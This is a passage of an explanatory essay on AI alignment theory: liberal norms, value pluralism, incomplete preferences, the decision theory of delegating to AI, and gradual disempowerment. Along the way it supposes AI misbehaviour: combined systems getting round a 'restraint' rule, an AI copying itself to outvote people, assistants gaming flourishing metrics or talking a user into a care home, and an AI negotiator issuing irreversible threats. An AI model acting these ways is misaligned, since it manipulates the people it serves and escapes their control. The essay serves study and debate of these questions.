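Carlsmith develops that idea in *Being nicer than Clippy*, whose title refers to an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. He asks readers to imagine a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main hobby is making paperclips. Boxes of them fill their garages and back gardens. A liberal society leaves these people alone, as it does stamp collectors, Mormons and a man called Jim who watches bad television while drunk. A utilitarian with enough power might interfere, because Jim would get more pleasure from Mozart,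 and the atoms in his body could produce even more pleasure if they were rearranged into something else.

Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do with their own lives and property a "meddling preference". He wants powerful agents, human or artificial, to deal with others by consent, respect their bodies and homes, and help them on their own terms when they can do so easily. These norms can determine who may decide without determining what is best. Outsiders may still cross a boundary, such as the walls of a home, to stop someone inside from violating another's. Parents may not abuse a child in private, and Carlsmith would also forbid people to torture conscious software on a home computer.

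Carlsmith then tests the norms on a harder case, in which the paperclip makers work hard, trade honestly and become the most powerful group on Earth. They leave everyone else large and secure gardens, but use most of the reachable universe for paperclips. They have broken no law and harmed nobody, yet Carlsmith thinks the result would be a catastrophic waste. He would compete with them for the empty galaxies, but he doesn't think their preference for paperclips would justify violence against them. Liberal norms can therefore keep the peace and still lead to a poor future. They also don't settle questions such as how far society may tax the rich paperclip makers and whether wild animals own their territory.

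Carlsmith would extend these norms to AI systems. Coherent extrapolated volition counts only human wishes. If people already share the world with AIs that matter morally, he sees no good reason to ignore the AIs' wishes just because they differ from ours, since the same reasoning would exclude many people. An obvious difficulty is that a single AI could outvote humanity by making ten billion copies of itself.

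About two years later, one reader who admired the series replied that niceness and boundaries would be a lovely answer to superintelligence, but "no such viable plan exists". Carlsmith doesn't claim to have such a plan, and he warns that philosophy can distract people from the technical problem of building AI that doesn't kill them.

A writer inspired by the series proposed a new aim for that technical work. Researchers usually try to make an AI's goals match those of its operators. This writer fears that success would let a small group impose its values on everyone permanently, and would prefer developers to build only "restrained" systems. A restrained system might look for a cure for cancer, but it would never pursue a goal such as maximising profit, where more is always better, so it would gain little by taking over the world. A reader responded with a case in which one AI writes a detailed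 plan for maximising profit and another carries it out. Each has a limited task, but together they maximise profit. Unless the definition of restraint covers combinations of systems, a company could easily get round it.

### Friction as a source of meaning

David Manheim, who had earlier helped classify the forms of Goodhart's law, went further than Carlsmith in two 2025 posts written with a co-author. They argued that limits and conflicts are part of what makes life meaningful, so an AI that removed them would do harm even if it respected everyone's boundaries. They described themselves as part of a conservative minority among alignment researchers, where conservatism meant a presumption in favour of existing rules and barriers until someone shows that they do harm.

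Their main example is family life. A child asks to stay up five more minutes, and after a hundred refusals a single yes sets a precedent. The child argues about each rule separately, and parents who defend the rules one at a time eventually lose them all. Some losses are hard to reverse. Once most ten-year-olds have smartphones, parents who refuse to give their child one look cruel. Manheim and his co-author fear that an AI designed to reduce discomfort would remove a whole society's painful limits in the same way, each for a sensible reason. A teenager might spend her time on virtual challenges that felt deeply meaningful without ever hearing anyone say no.

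Manheim and his co-author would therefore give AI systems responsibilities instead of goals. The American government, for example, has a duty not to suppress speech, but it doesn't have to ensure that everyone gets heard. An official can fulfil that duty completely, whereas a system told to maximise free expression would always have more to do. The distinction is less helpful when people need a result. "Make sure no child here goes hungry" is a responsibility too, and meeting it may require taxes. They are wary of guarantees like this because they create unlimited obligations, but many people would accept quite a large obligation to feed a child.

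They also think people should hand over power slowly and publicly, with vetoes, expiry dates and a way to take it back after mistakes. People should not deploy anything they could not later withdraw, in their view. They admit they have no complete plan, and they expect that if people build AI more intelligent than themselves, people will eventually lose control.

Their readers raised several objections. One thought they had misunderstood coherent extrapolated volition, which acts only where people's wishes agree. If conservatives would still value their traditions after learning more and thinking longer, the AI would have no mandate to dissolve them. The reply was that a solution might destroy something valuable if it came from an AI rather than from people working it out themselves. The reader pointed out that an objection to resolving conflict efficiently, taken literally, would condemn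 democracy, markets and mediation. The narrower claim offered in response was that conflict isn't good in itself, but people may lose something when a solution bypasses them. That is much more plausible, and close to what Simon wrote about residents designing their own city.

Other readers doubted that the old barriers could survive. People who adapt to a powerful technology outcompete those who don't, so only a world government could protect traditional ways of life, and few conservatives want one. People also tolerate each other's values partly because they depend on one another, and a self-sufficient AI would depend on nobody. Manheim and his co-author largely accepted that current trends threaten what they value, but said they were first asking what future to want. That is a reasonable first question, but it leaves open whether anyone could bring that future about.

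Another objection was that strict rules suit hard times, and AI will probably bring abundance. They replied that people always find something new to be short of, and now regard internet access and washing machines as necessities. If so, people will keep creating friction for themselves, and an AI that tries to abolish it will succeed less than the two posts suggest.

### Which frictions are worth keeping

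In 1848, soon after James Young Simpson began giving women chloroform in childbirth, the American obstetrician Charles Meigs objected that labour pain was a desirable and healthy sign of the life force. Manheim and his co-author avoid his mistake because they support the fight against disease, suffering and death, but they worry about what will give life meaning if humanity eliminates all three. Doctors can't use this worry to decide where to stop, because if it was right to cure the first hundred diseases, people with the last one have just as strong a claim to be cured.

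It also matters who bears the friction. A marathon runner chooses the distance and can drop out, but someone who has to fill in a forty-page form to claim a disability benefit did not choose it, and the applicants most likely to give up are often the ones who most need the money. Other frictions are worth keeping even though the people who bear them would like them gone. Having to get a warrant slows the police down but protects the person whose house they want to search. An AI that made warrants instant and automatic would save time by removing most of that protection.

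That suggests keeping the frictions people choose for themselves and those that restrain people with power over others. Bedtime is neither kind. Parents impose it mainly so that the child sleeps, and most would avoid the quarrel if the child slept as well without it. Manheim and his co-author would answer that the quarrel shows the child that someone cares enough to set limits. They would have a point, though parents can show that care in other ways.

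Smartphones are harder, because one family can't keep the old arrangement by itself. A child who is the only one in her class without a phone misses the others' plans, but she would miss much less if none of them had one. Letting each family choose may therefore remove an option that most of them would have preferred, so parents can reasonably agree on a rule for the whole class. They would still have to exempt a child with diabetes whose glucose monitor sends its readings to a phone.

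The principle of reversibility needs exceptions too. The health workers who eradicated smallpox intended the result to be permanent, and each year of delay would have caused more deaths, which are also irreversible. The case for keeping a change reversible is stronger when it transfers power. A city that lets an AI run its water supply can keep a few engineers who know how to work the pumps by hand, at little cost to its residents.

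## 2024 to 2026: alternatives to maximising human preferences

Carlsmith's norms concern when a powerful agent should stay out of other people's lives. But people also ask AI systems for advice, and developers have to decide what good advice is. For example, Helen asks an AI assistant whether her mother, Irene, should move into a care home. Irene is 84 and of sound mind, and has fallen twice this year in the house where she has lived for fifty years. Helen lives nearby and works full time.

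The usual approach is to find out what people prefer and give them as much of it as possible. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The sample comes from work that cites four influential papers, most of them about training AI on human feedback, so it probably leans towards preferences more than the field does.

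In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute three assumptions behind maximising human preferences. The first is that preferences represent human values well enough. The second is that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible. The third is that an AI system will behave safely and in line with people's values if developers align it with the preferences of one or more people.

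### Fitting values onto one scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences will often guess wrongly in a new situation. If Helen prefers the care home for her mother, for example, her preference ranks the options but doesn't show whether she fears another fall, thinks her mother is lonely or wants her own weekends back. An assistant needs to know the reason, because a stairlift and an alarm might change Helen's mind if she fears a fall, but not if she has one of the other reasons.

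Learning preferences from choices also tends to put everything on one scale. A common model assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. If U(care) and U(home) are the utilities of the two options, the probability that someone chooses the care home is

P(care) = exp(β·U(care)) / [exp(β·U(care)) + exp(β·U(home))],

where a higher β means fewer slips. With β = 1, people split evenly when the utilities are equal, and 88% choose the care home when it is 2 points ahead.

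Suppose developers put Helen's question to 100 people and 50 choose each option. The model will treat the options as equally good and predict that 88 of the 100 would choose the care home if it were improved by 2 points. But perhaps many of them couldn't rank the options and answered only because they had to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises researchers for generally collecting preference data this way, without letting people reply that two things are incomparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people do find some options incomparable. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy despite a severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

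An assistant could still ask Irene and Helen to score the options on what matters to them.

| Option | Safety | Company | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, with a daily carer | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Care home | 9 | 7 | 3 |

If the three columns count equally, the care home scores 19 and home scores 18. If independence counts w times as much as each of the others, home scores 9 + 9w and the care home 16 + 3w, so home scores higher when w is above about 1.17. The scores don't show what w should be, and Irene may well choose a higher number than Helen.

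A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to offer a way to combine their views. It assumes that Irene, Helen and the AI satisfy the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers whatever both women prefer. The AI must then maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi favoured equal ones, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person they would be should treat each possibility as equally likely. But it is Irene's home, and with equal weights the preferences of a son who wanted to sell it would count as much as his mother's.

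Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three steps instead. People evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then decide, sometimes without a complete ranking. An assistant that worked this way could show Irene the three columns without adding them up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work in narrow settings where people readily trade one thing for another, such as buying groceries, planning a journey or checking maths homework.

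### Chang on options that are on a par

A student might think hard about a career in law and one in philosophy, and judge that neither is better. If the two were equally good, adding $1,000 to the law salary would make law the better choice. But the student might still not think law is better after the raise, in which case the two careers were not equally good before it.

Careers in law and philosophy needn't be incomparable either, since a brilliant career in law is clearly better than a dismal one in philosophy. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang therefore proposes a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Two options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically, each is better in some respects and they are similar in overall value.

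The salary test alone doesn't prove that parity exists. Someone looking at two jars of about 10,000 coins each may be unable to tell which holds more, and adding one coin to the first won't settle it. Yet either one jar holds more or they hold the same number. The student may likewise be unsure which career is better. In earlier work, Chang answered this objection with an example about taste. A woman who has just sipped coffee and tea knows how much she enjoys each, but may judge neither tastier, and slightly better coffee needn't change that. This answer works for drinks if people know their own tastes that well. In choices about careers and care homes, ignorance and parity usually occur together, and an assistant can reduce the ignorance by finding out facts such as how often residents of a particular home fall.

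Chang thinks the difference matters because it changes what a chooser may do. If the problem is uncertainty, vagueness or true incomparability, nothing about the options rules out flipping a coin. If the options are on a par, how they compare never justifies a coin flip, though an outside reason, such as a lack of time, might.

A person can instead commit to one of the options. On Chang's wider account of hard choices, commitment gives her a reason she did not have before. A student who commits to philosophy makes it the best career for her, rather than discovering that it already was. If she drifted into law because her parents liked the idea, she would not have made it the best career for her.

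If this is right, even a perfect forecast could not replace the decision. An AI might correctly predict that Irene would commit to staying at home, but she would not have the reason her commitment creates until she made it. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Chang concludes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human to decide.

Chang proposes that designers build machines that can recognise hard choices, which she says current designs do not allow for. She does not want a complete ban on machines making choices. She doubts that any government could enforce one worldwide, and notes that algorithms already decide which news people read and whether they qualify for a mortgage.

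*AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that arbitrary picking is acceptable in some hard choices, and that waiting for a person can defeat the purpose of automation. If an AI orders Irene's shopping, it shouldn't stop to ask whether she would rather commit to pears or plums. The objection is much weaker against asking her before she gives up her house. Options can be on a par in both cases, so parity alone can't determine when a machine should hand a decision back. Designers also need to consider the stakes, whether the person can reverse the choice, and whose life it affects. Irene would have to make the commitment about her house herself, even though Helen asked the question.

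### Sure losses and the defence of maximising

The classic defence of maximising is that people who violate its axioms can lose money for certain. For example, a care-home resident might prefer a garden room to a street room, a street room to a courtyard room, and a courtyard room to a garden room. If she starts in the garden room, she will pay £10 to move to the courtyard room, £10 to move to the street room and £10 to move back to the garden room, leaving her £30 poorer in the room she started in. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it is a good reason not to have preferences that run in a circle.

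Money pumps can also work against people whose preferences merely have gaps. Suppose the student holds the better-paid law offer. She has no preference between it and philosophy, so she agrees to swap. She also has no preference between philosophy and the law job at its original salary, so she swaps again. She ends up with the same law job at a salary $1,000 lower. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit the philosopher Johan Gustafsson with the most extensive version of this argument. He uses it to defend completeness, the axiom that a rational person can rank any two options, and then to derive the other axioms.

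They reply with an argument from another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, that the student loses only if she ignores what she has already given up. If she follows a rule never to accept an option worse than one she turned down earlier, she will refuse the second swap. Sami Petersen later worked out a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

The reply works for gaps in preferences, but not for circular preferences. It also requires the student to remember her past choices, and two people with the same options and tastes may have to choose differently because of what each has turned down. Gustafsson thinks a rational choice should depend only on what lies ahead. But a family that gave up a good ground-floor flat for a place in a care home has reason to pause before moving back into a worse flat at the same rent, and an assistant could usefully remind them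 of the flat they gave up.

A defender of maximising might add that the rule makes the student behave as though she ranked philosophy above the lower-paid law job, so her choices gradually complete her ranking. That seems true, but she completes it herself by choosing, and an AI could not have found the full ranking in her earlier preferences.

Some contributors to the theory have doubted its completeness axiom. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, a family of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, whereas complete preferences need only one. One option counts as better only if every function in the family ranks it higher.

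For Irene, the set might contain every value of w from 1 to 1.5. The care home wins by 19 to 18 when w is 1, and living at home wins by 22.5 to 20.5 when w is 1.5, so neither is better overall. Raising the care home's safety score from 9 to 9.2 would not change that, just as the extra $1,000 did not settle the choice of career. The method can still help by ruling out some options. For example, a second care home that scores 8 for safety and matches the first on everything else loses to it at every value of w.

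The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2025), who defends decision theory in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, similarly advises people who can't agree on a utility function to try a class of them or compare a few plausible ones. She treats the theory as a method for thinking through trade-offs, which people can apply to the same problem in several ways.

Hullman also points out that people's irrationality doesn't refute a theory of how they ought to choose. If Helen makes a mistake adding up care-home fees, nobody concludes that arithmetic is wrong. This fully answers critics who cite only human biases, but not Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who deny that perfectly rational people would need a complete ranking.

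They also argue that many utility functions are too complicated for any realistic computer to maximise consistently, which is a practical reason to approximate. They add that the theory rules out very little, because even a system that does nothing can count as maximising some utility function. This second argument also weakens a common complaint against maximisers. If almost any behaviour fits the description, calling an assistant a utility maximiser is not in itself a criticism, and the critic has to show what is wrong with its particular objective.

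Hullman's broadest claim is that anyone who evaluates decisions assumes a decision problem, whether or not they state it. One reader of her post had built a model for scheduling salmon fishing in British Columbia. A critic called it worthless because nobody could measure the salmon population accurately. The reader agreed about the measurements, but thought that the critic, without a model, was making even more guesses. Helen would probably learn something from writing down how much safety she would trade for independence.

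But people can criticise a decision without having ranked all the alternatives. If Helen moved her mother without asking her, a neighbour could call that wrong without having an opinion on which option was better. A modeller could add points for consulting Irene, but a large enough gain in safety would then justify leaving her out. Another of Hullman's readers accepted that AI might often decide better, yet wanted people to make some decisions so that somebody would feel responsible for the harm. Hullman replied that this will sometimes conflict with minimising harm across a population, which is true. She also replied that many organisations already decide by impersonal rules, but that does little to make the loss of responsibility less serious.

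### Four assistants for Irene

**An assistant that follows the norms of its role.** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards suited to its social role. The people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. They think developers already do something like this, because raters who pick the more helpful of two chatbot answers are judging how good each is as an answer, not reporting what they want for their own lives.

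For a general-purpose system, the standard is a good human assistant. It doesn't assume it knows what people value, admits when a choice is hard, helps them choose without trying to optimise their lives, lets their values change without manipulating them, and respects other people. It would tell Helen about the costs and the risks of another fall, and suggest asking Irene what she wants. It might refuse to help Helen write a letter meant to frighten her mother into moving.

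This is easy to understand because people already know what to expect from a good solicitor or social worker. But a good social worker sometimes makes a recommendation. If Irene kept leaving the gas on and no carer could come at night, an assistant that only listed the options would be failing her. The standard allows a firm recommendation when the choice isn't hard, so a lot depends on whether the system can tell which choices are hard.

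Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose leaving gaps in the assistant's own preferences, so that it ranks outcomes within a task but doesn't rank one task against another. An assistant that tried to collect as much reward as possible across all its tasks would gain by persuading Helen to ask for something easier, such as a list of care homes instead of a weekly rota of carers. The gaps would remove that incentive. They acknowledged in 2024 that it was unclear how to engineer this at scale.

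In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems and institutions should represent "thick" values, meaning values together with the reasons, practices and social meanings that support them. They also think written principles are too loose. For example, if a student asks for help with a take-home exam, a system told to "be helpful" might give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas, and the instruction doesn't settle which it should do.

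Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed a method called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply in a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted to quote the Bible against abortion but came to focus on whether she could consult a trusted mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another becomes wiser, and an algorithm uses those judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is good evidence that people accept the method, but it doesn't show that the winning values are wise.

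An interview like this could help Irene a great deal. She might explain that to her, independence means deciding when to eat and who comes through her door. Some care homes allow that, and some live-in carers don't, so the family might find an option it had overlooked.

But the interviewer could also suggest values that Irene doesn't hold, and she might simply accept them. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem against systems based on plain text, but it applies to their own interviews too. The method also tries to filter out slogans. If Irene says that a daughter should look after her mother, someone has to decide whether that is a slogan or one of her deepest values.

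**An assistant that fits its community.** In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the idea that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree. The title's image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt rather than seeing a deep truth more clearly. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think AI researchers should ask how people who keep disagreeing can live together. They want communities to shape the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society, and they want many overlapping authorities to share control so that no one group dominates.

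In a community where adult children usually take their parents in, Irene's assistant might first ask whether she could live with Helen, while elsewhere it might first suggest sheltered housing. Neither family's assistant would treat its customs as a mistake. The difficulty comes when a custom burdens someone who doesn't accept it. Helen may not want to give up her job to care for her mother, even if everyone at Irene's church expects a daughter to do so. The proposal would protect her much better if she could choose a different assistant.

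One reader objected that some practices are moral atrocities that people should oppose rather than compromise on. Leibo and colleagues allow for widely shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, but regard it as a rule societies have built to protect coexistence, not a timeless truth. Another reader thought Leibo and colleagues had misread coherent extrapolated volition, which is meant to act only where people's values already agree. They answered that anyone who measures agreement must do so from within a particular culture, and may mistake local values for universal ones. That is a serious problem for anyone building such a system. It is also a problem for the quilt, because somebody has to decide which groups count as communities and who speaks for them.

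**An assistant that promotes flourishing.** *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology long concentrated on illness. It calls for AI systems that help people flourish while leaving users and communities to define flourishing. It distinguishes guidance that a user has agreed to, such as being held to her own long-term goals, from guidance towards goals that somebody else sets for her. It would also let users choose a system that simply follows instructions.

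This assistant would do the most for Irene. If she had told it last year that she wanted to stay active and see people, it might notice that she no longer goes to church and suggest getting a lift there, even though she had asked only about a stairlift. That could matter a great deal to a lonely woman who would never raise the subject. But if she now said she'd rather be left alone, the assistant would have to choose between the goal she gave it last year and what she says today. Laukkonen and colleagues do not say when a system may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of their longer-term good, or who is entitled to define that good.

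In most families, all four assistants would probably give similar advice, starting with talking to Irene. They would differ most when she wanted something dangerous or when her community expected something that she or Helen rejected. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because the proposals share authors. Tan Zhi-Xuan worked on both *Beyond Preferences* and *Full-Stack Alignment*, and Sébastien Krier worked on both the quilt essay and *Positive Alignment*. Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick values as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

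### Whether an objective comes back

Developers still have to train these assistants and check whether they work, so each proposal needs a measure of success. The table lists measures developers could plausibly use and shows how an assistant could score well on each while serving Irene badly.

| Proposal | A likely measure | How a high score could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Role norms | Ratings of how well the system behaves as an assistant | Raters like its careful questions, but Irene needed a clear warning |
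| Thick values | How often people endorse the values it attributes to them | Irene accepts a flattering description of herself |
| Quilt | Approval and disapproval from the community | Nobody complains, because Helen gives up her job in silence |
| Positive alignment | Changes in how independent, capable and connected users feel | Irene feels independent after the system has talked her into moving |

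Two of the proposals openly reintroduce an objective for AI to optimise. Laukkonen and colleagues call for AI that optimises towards "positive attractors", stable patterns of behaviour that benefit people, and suggest using short-term changes in users' feelings as proxies for long-term flourishing. They also warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise, and write that a flourishing life may include struggle and even suffering. A developer could try to respect both points by tracking several measures and letting users choose among them. But those measures can fail like any other proxy once the developer trains a system to raise them.

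Edelman and colleagues go further in their plans for the economy. They imagine intermediaries that bargain for thousands of customers at once and pay an AI company according to how much it contributes to their flourishing, as judged by the customers' own values. That should be better than paying for hours spent on an app, but the company would also earn more if its system merely taught people to give higher flourishing scores. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the measure would have to resist manipulation, and list how to achieve that as an open question.

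The alternatives are still worthwhile even though they bring back an objective, because it matters a great deal what the objective covers. Suppose people like Irene report an average well-being of 7.0 out of 10 after moving into a care home and 6.5 after staying at home. A system rewarded for her well-being gains half a point on average by steering her into the care home. A system rewarded for giving accurate information, asking what she wants and respecting her answer can get full marks whichever she chooses, even though developers would have optimised it too.

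An assistant given an objective for its own conduct could follow every norm while the people it advised kept falling down the stairs, as any defender of maximising would notice. Someone therefore has to check outcomes too, though outcomes needn't be the system's reward. Researchers could follow up a thousand families after a year and give the results to the people who write the norms. If families who received no recommendation often put off the decision until someone fell again, the norm writers might require the assistant to make a recommendation when the danger is clear, while still leaving the choice to Irene.

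## 2025 to 2026: when handing decisions to AI is rational, and whether limits would last

Irene may be happy to leave some choices to her assistant, such as which electricity tariff to buy. People already let others decide for them, even when those others have different interests. An investor pays an adviser fees she would rather keep because the adviser picks better funds than she would. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* when similar reasoning justifies delegating to an AI system whose values are only roughly right.

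Herrmann and colleagues' answer depends on three factors. Accuracy is how well the AI's beliefs match the world. Alignment is how closely its objectives match those of the person delegating. Reach is the range of choices open to it, which determines the kinds of problem it can take on. The person is unsure about all three but has to decide anyway. They assume that both the person and the AI maximise expected utility. They admit that real systems rarely do, but expect opaque systems to be even harder to trust than the ideal ones in their model.

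### Delegating every decision

Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2, and Alice thinks they are equally likely. One option is worth 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, and the other is worth the reverse. Either option has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

An AI shares Alice's values but has more information. In state 1, it assigns an 80% probability to state 1, so it chooses the option that pays in that state, which has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In state 2, it assigns a 90% probability to state 2, so it chooses the other option, which has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The AI is never certain, but it chooses correctly in both states, so delegating is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 to Alice.

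Whether she should let it make all her decisions is a harder question. She would have to expect its choice to be at least as good as her own for every possible set of options. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that, if the two share the same values, this is true exactly when she totally trusts the AI's beliefs:

E_Alice[X | E_AI(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

In words, if Alice learned that the AI expected some quantity to be at least t, she would expect at least t as well. To see why she needs this much trust, suppose that for some quantity X, she would still expect less than t after learning that the AI expected at least t. If the choice is between X and a sure payment of t, the AI takes X when it expects X to be at least t. In those cases Alice would expect less from X than from the payment, so she does better by taking the payment herself.

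Herrmann and colleagues prove a second theorem for an AI with different values. Let u be Alice's utility function, v the AI's, and K everything she would learn by finding out what the AI believes and values. She should delegate every decision if and only if, for any two acts a and b and any K that might turn out to be true,

if E_Alice[u(a) | K] > E_Alice[u(b) | K], then E_AI[v(a)] > E_AI[v(b)].

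So whenever learning K would lead Alice to prefer one act to another, the AI must have the same preference. The theorem assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that people can build new acts by combining old ones. Under these assumptions, if Alice and the AI would disagree about one pair of acts in one situation, there is a decision that matters only in that situation, and Alice would do better to make it herself.

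Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating everything to an AI requires near-perfect alignment. The condition is so strict that an AI that would cost its user a penny on one choice in a million fails it. But their theorem doesn't measure how much the user would lose, and few people want to delegate everything.

### Delegating one kind of decision

The conditions are much weaker for a narrow class of decisions. Suppose Alice will be offered a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, but doesn't yet know the price. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The AI will forecast either 60% or 40%. She believes it is far too cautious, and that it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% forecast. Herrmann and colleagues use this bet, with a ticket that pays $1, to show that she should delegate the decision to the AI whatever the price turns out to be. The table gives her expected profit at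 three prices.

| Ticket price | Alice decides alone | The AI decides | Alice hears the forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $20 | $20 | $35 |
| $50 | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| $90 | $0 | $0 | $5 |

The AI never does worse than Alice does alone, and it does better at prices between $40 and $60. They would still disagree about some bets. For example, if the AI forecasts a 60% chance of rain, it turns down a $90 ticket that Alice would want if she knew the forecast.

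The last column, which isn't in the paper, bears on whether an AI should decide or only advise. If Alice can get the forecast in time, interpret it correctly and choose from the same options, she never does worse by deciding for herself than by delegating. So she needs some other reason to delegate. She may face too many decisions to look at each one, or she may use advice badly, as most of the judges in the bail research did when they overrode the algorithm.

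She can also delegate for a while and then reconsider. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning from results when decisions are frequent and mistakes do little harm, but warn that this works less well as the stakes rise. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) found in simulations that switching control between a person and an AI worked better than leaving it permanently with either. The person tended to take over after incidents and hand control back during quiet periods, which helps only if the incidents are visible. Asking a person to approve every step is not a reliable substitute. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who get too many requests start approving them without really checking. They may then be blamed for results they did not control.

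### Reach changes the problems

An AI may also have opportunities that Alice lacks. In another of the paper's examples, she and the AI share the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if the box's average payoff is at least zero.

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average if opened | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
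| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | AI only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | AI only |

If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 by herself, because she leaves box 3 shut, while the AI averages 1.9. She would still gain by delegating if the AI charged her 1 each time. Even an AI whose goal was to harm her could be worth using, provided the worst it could do was better than the best she could do alone.

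Greater reach can also make things worse. Herrmann and colleagues mention an AI that is capable of sophisticated manipulation, or that gets its owner into high-stakes automated negotiations. Their boxes make this danger look smaller than it is, because anyone can refuse a box and get zero. A company whose AI negotiator has threatened its main supplier can't undo the threat.

### The value of deciding for oneself

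In this framework, an option is worth the same to Alice whoever picks it. That is fine for a bet on rain, but it leaves out anything people gain by choosing for themselves. Irene may want to decide where she lives even if an AI would decide slightly better.

The following extension is an illustration and does not come from Herrmann and colleagues. Suppose Irene gains k points if she makes the right choice and loses k if she makes the wrong one. She is right with probability r, and the AI is right with probability s. Deciding alone is worth k(2r − 1) and delegating is worth k(2s − 1). Let d be the value to her of making the decision herself. She should then delegate only if

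2k(s − r) > d.

| Decision | k | r | s | Gain from delegating | Gain if the AI were never wrong | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which electricity tariff to buy | 5 | 60% | 95% | 3.5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Which of two heart medicines to take | 50 | 50% | 90% | 40 | 50 | 5 |
| Whether to move into a care home | 20 | 80% | 90% | 4 | 8 | 10 |

Irene would delegate all three decisions if d were left out, but including it leads her to keep the decision about the care home. A better AI would not change that, because even a perfect one would gain her only 8 points. The last row is also valid only if one choice is right before she makes it, which Chang would deny if the options are on a par.

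In the two-state example, Alice should decide for herself if d is above 1. If d is above zero for every decision, she should never delegate all of them, however much she trusts the AI, because she would lose d whenever the AI chose what she would have chosen anyway.

For some decisions d is negative. A man asked whether doctors should switch off his father's ventilator may be relieved if somebody else decides. d should also count for much less when the choice mainly affects other people. The value a judge places on making the decision, for example, does not justify keeping a defendant in jail.

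### How sensible handovers could add up

Even if everyone weighed their own decisions correctly, the combined result could be something nobody wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. People now influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies. They also have a less obvious influence, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more, because economies, cultures and governments have always needed human work and thought.

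**The economy.** About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce coffee because people with wages want to buy it. If AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human managers will lose business to those that don't. Students will stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which will make people even harder to employ. As wages shrink, companies will have less reason to make what people want. People might still grow richer while losing their say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

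**Culture.** An ideology that ruined its followers could once spread only so far, because it needed living people to pass it on. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas without that limit, and can test many more versions to find the ones people can't resist. People will often welcome these systems, since an AI friend or tutor is endlessly patient.

Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. They also depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and using AI police would need its citizens much less. The closest existing parallel is a state funded by oil revenue, which can ignore the people it doesn't tax.

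Protecting people in one of these areas can weaken them in another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people won't starve, but they will depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with their diagnosis and finds all the known options horrible.

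*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back, so dependence alone does not amount to disempowerment.

### Who would lose power

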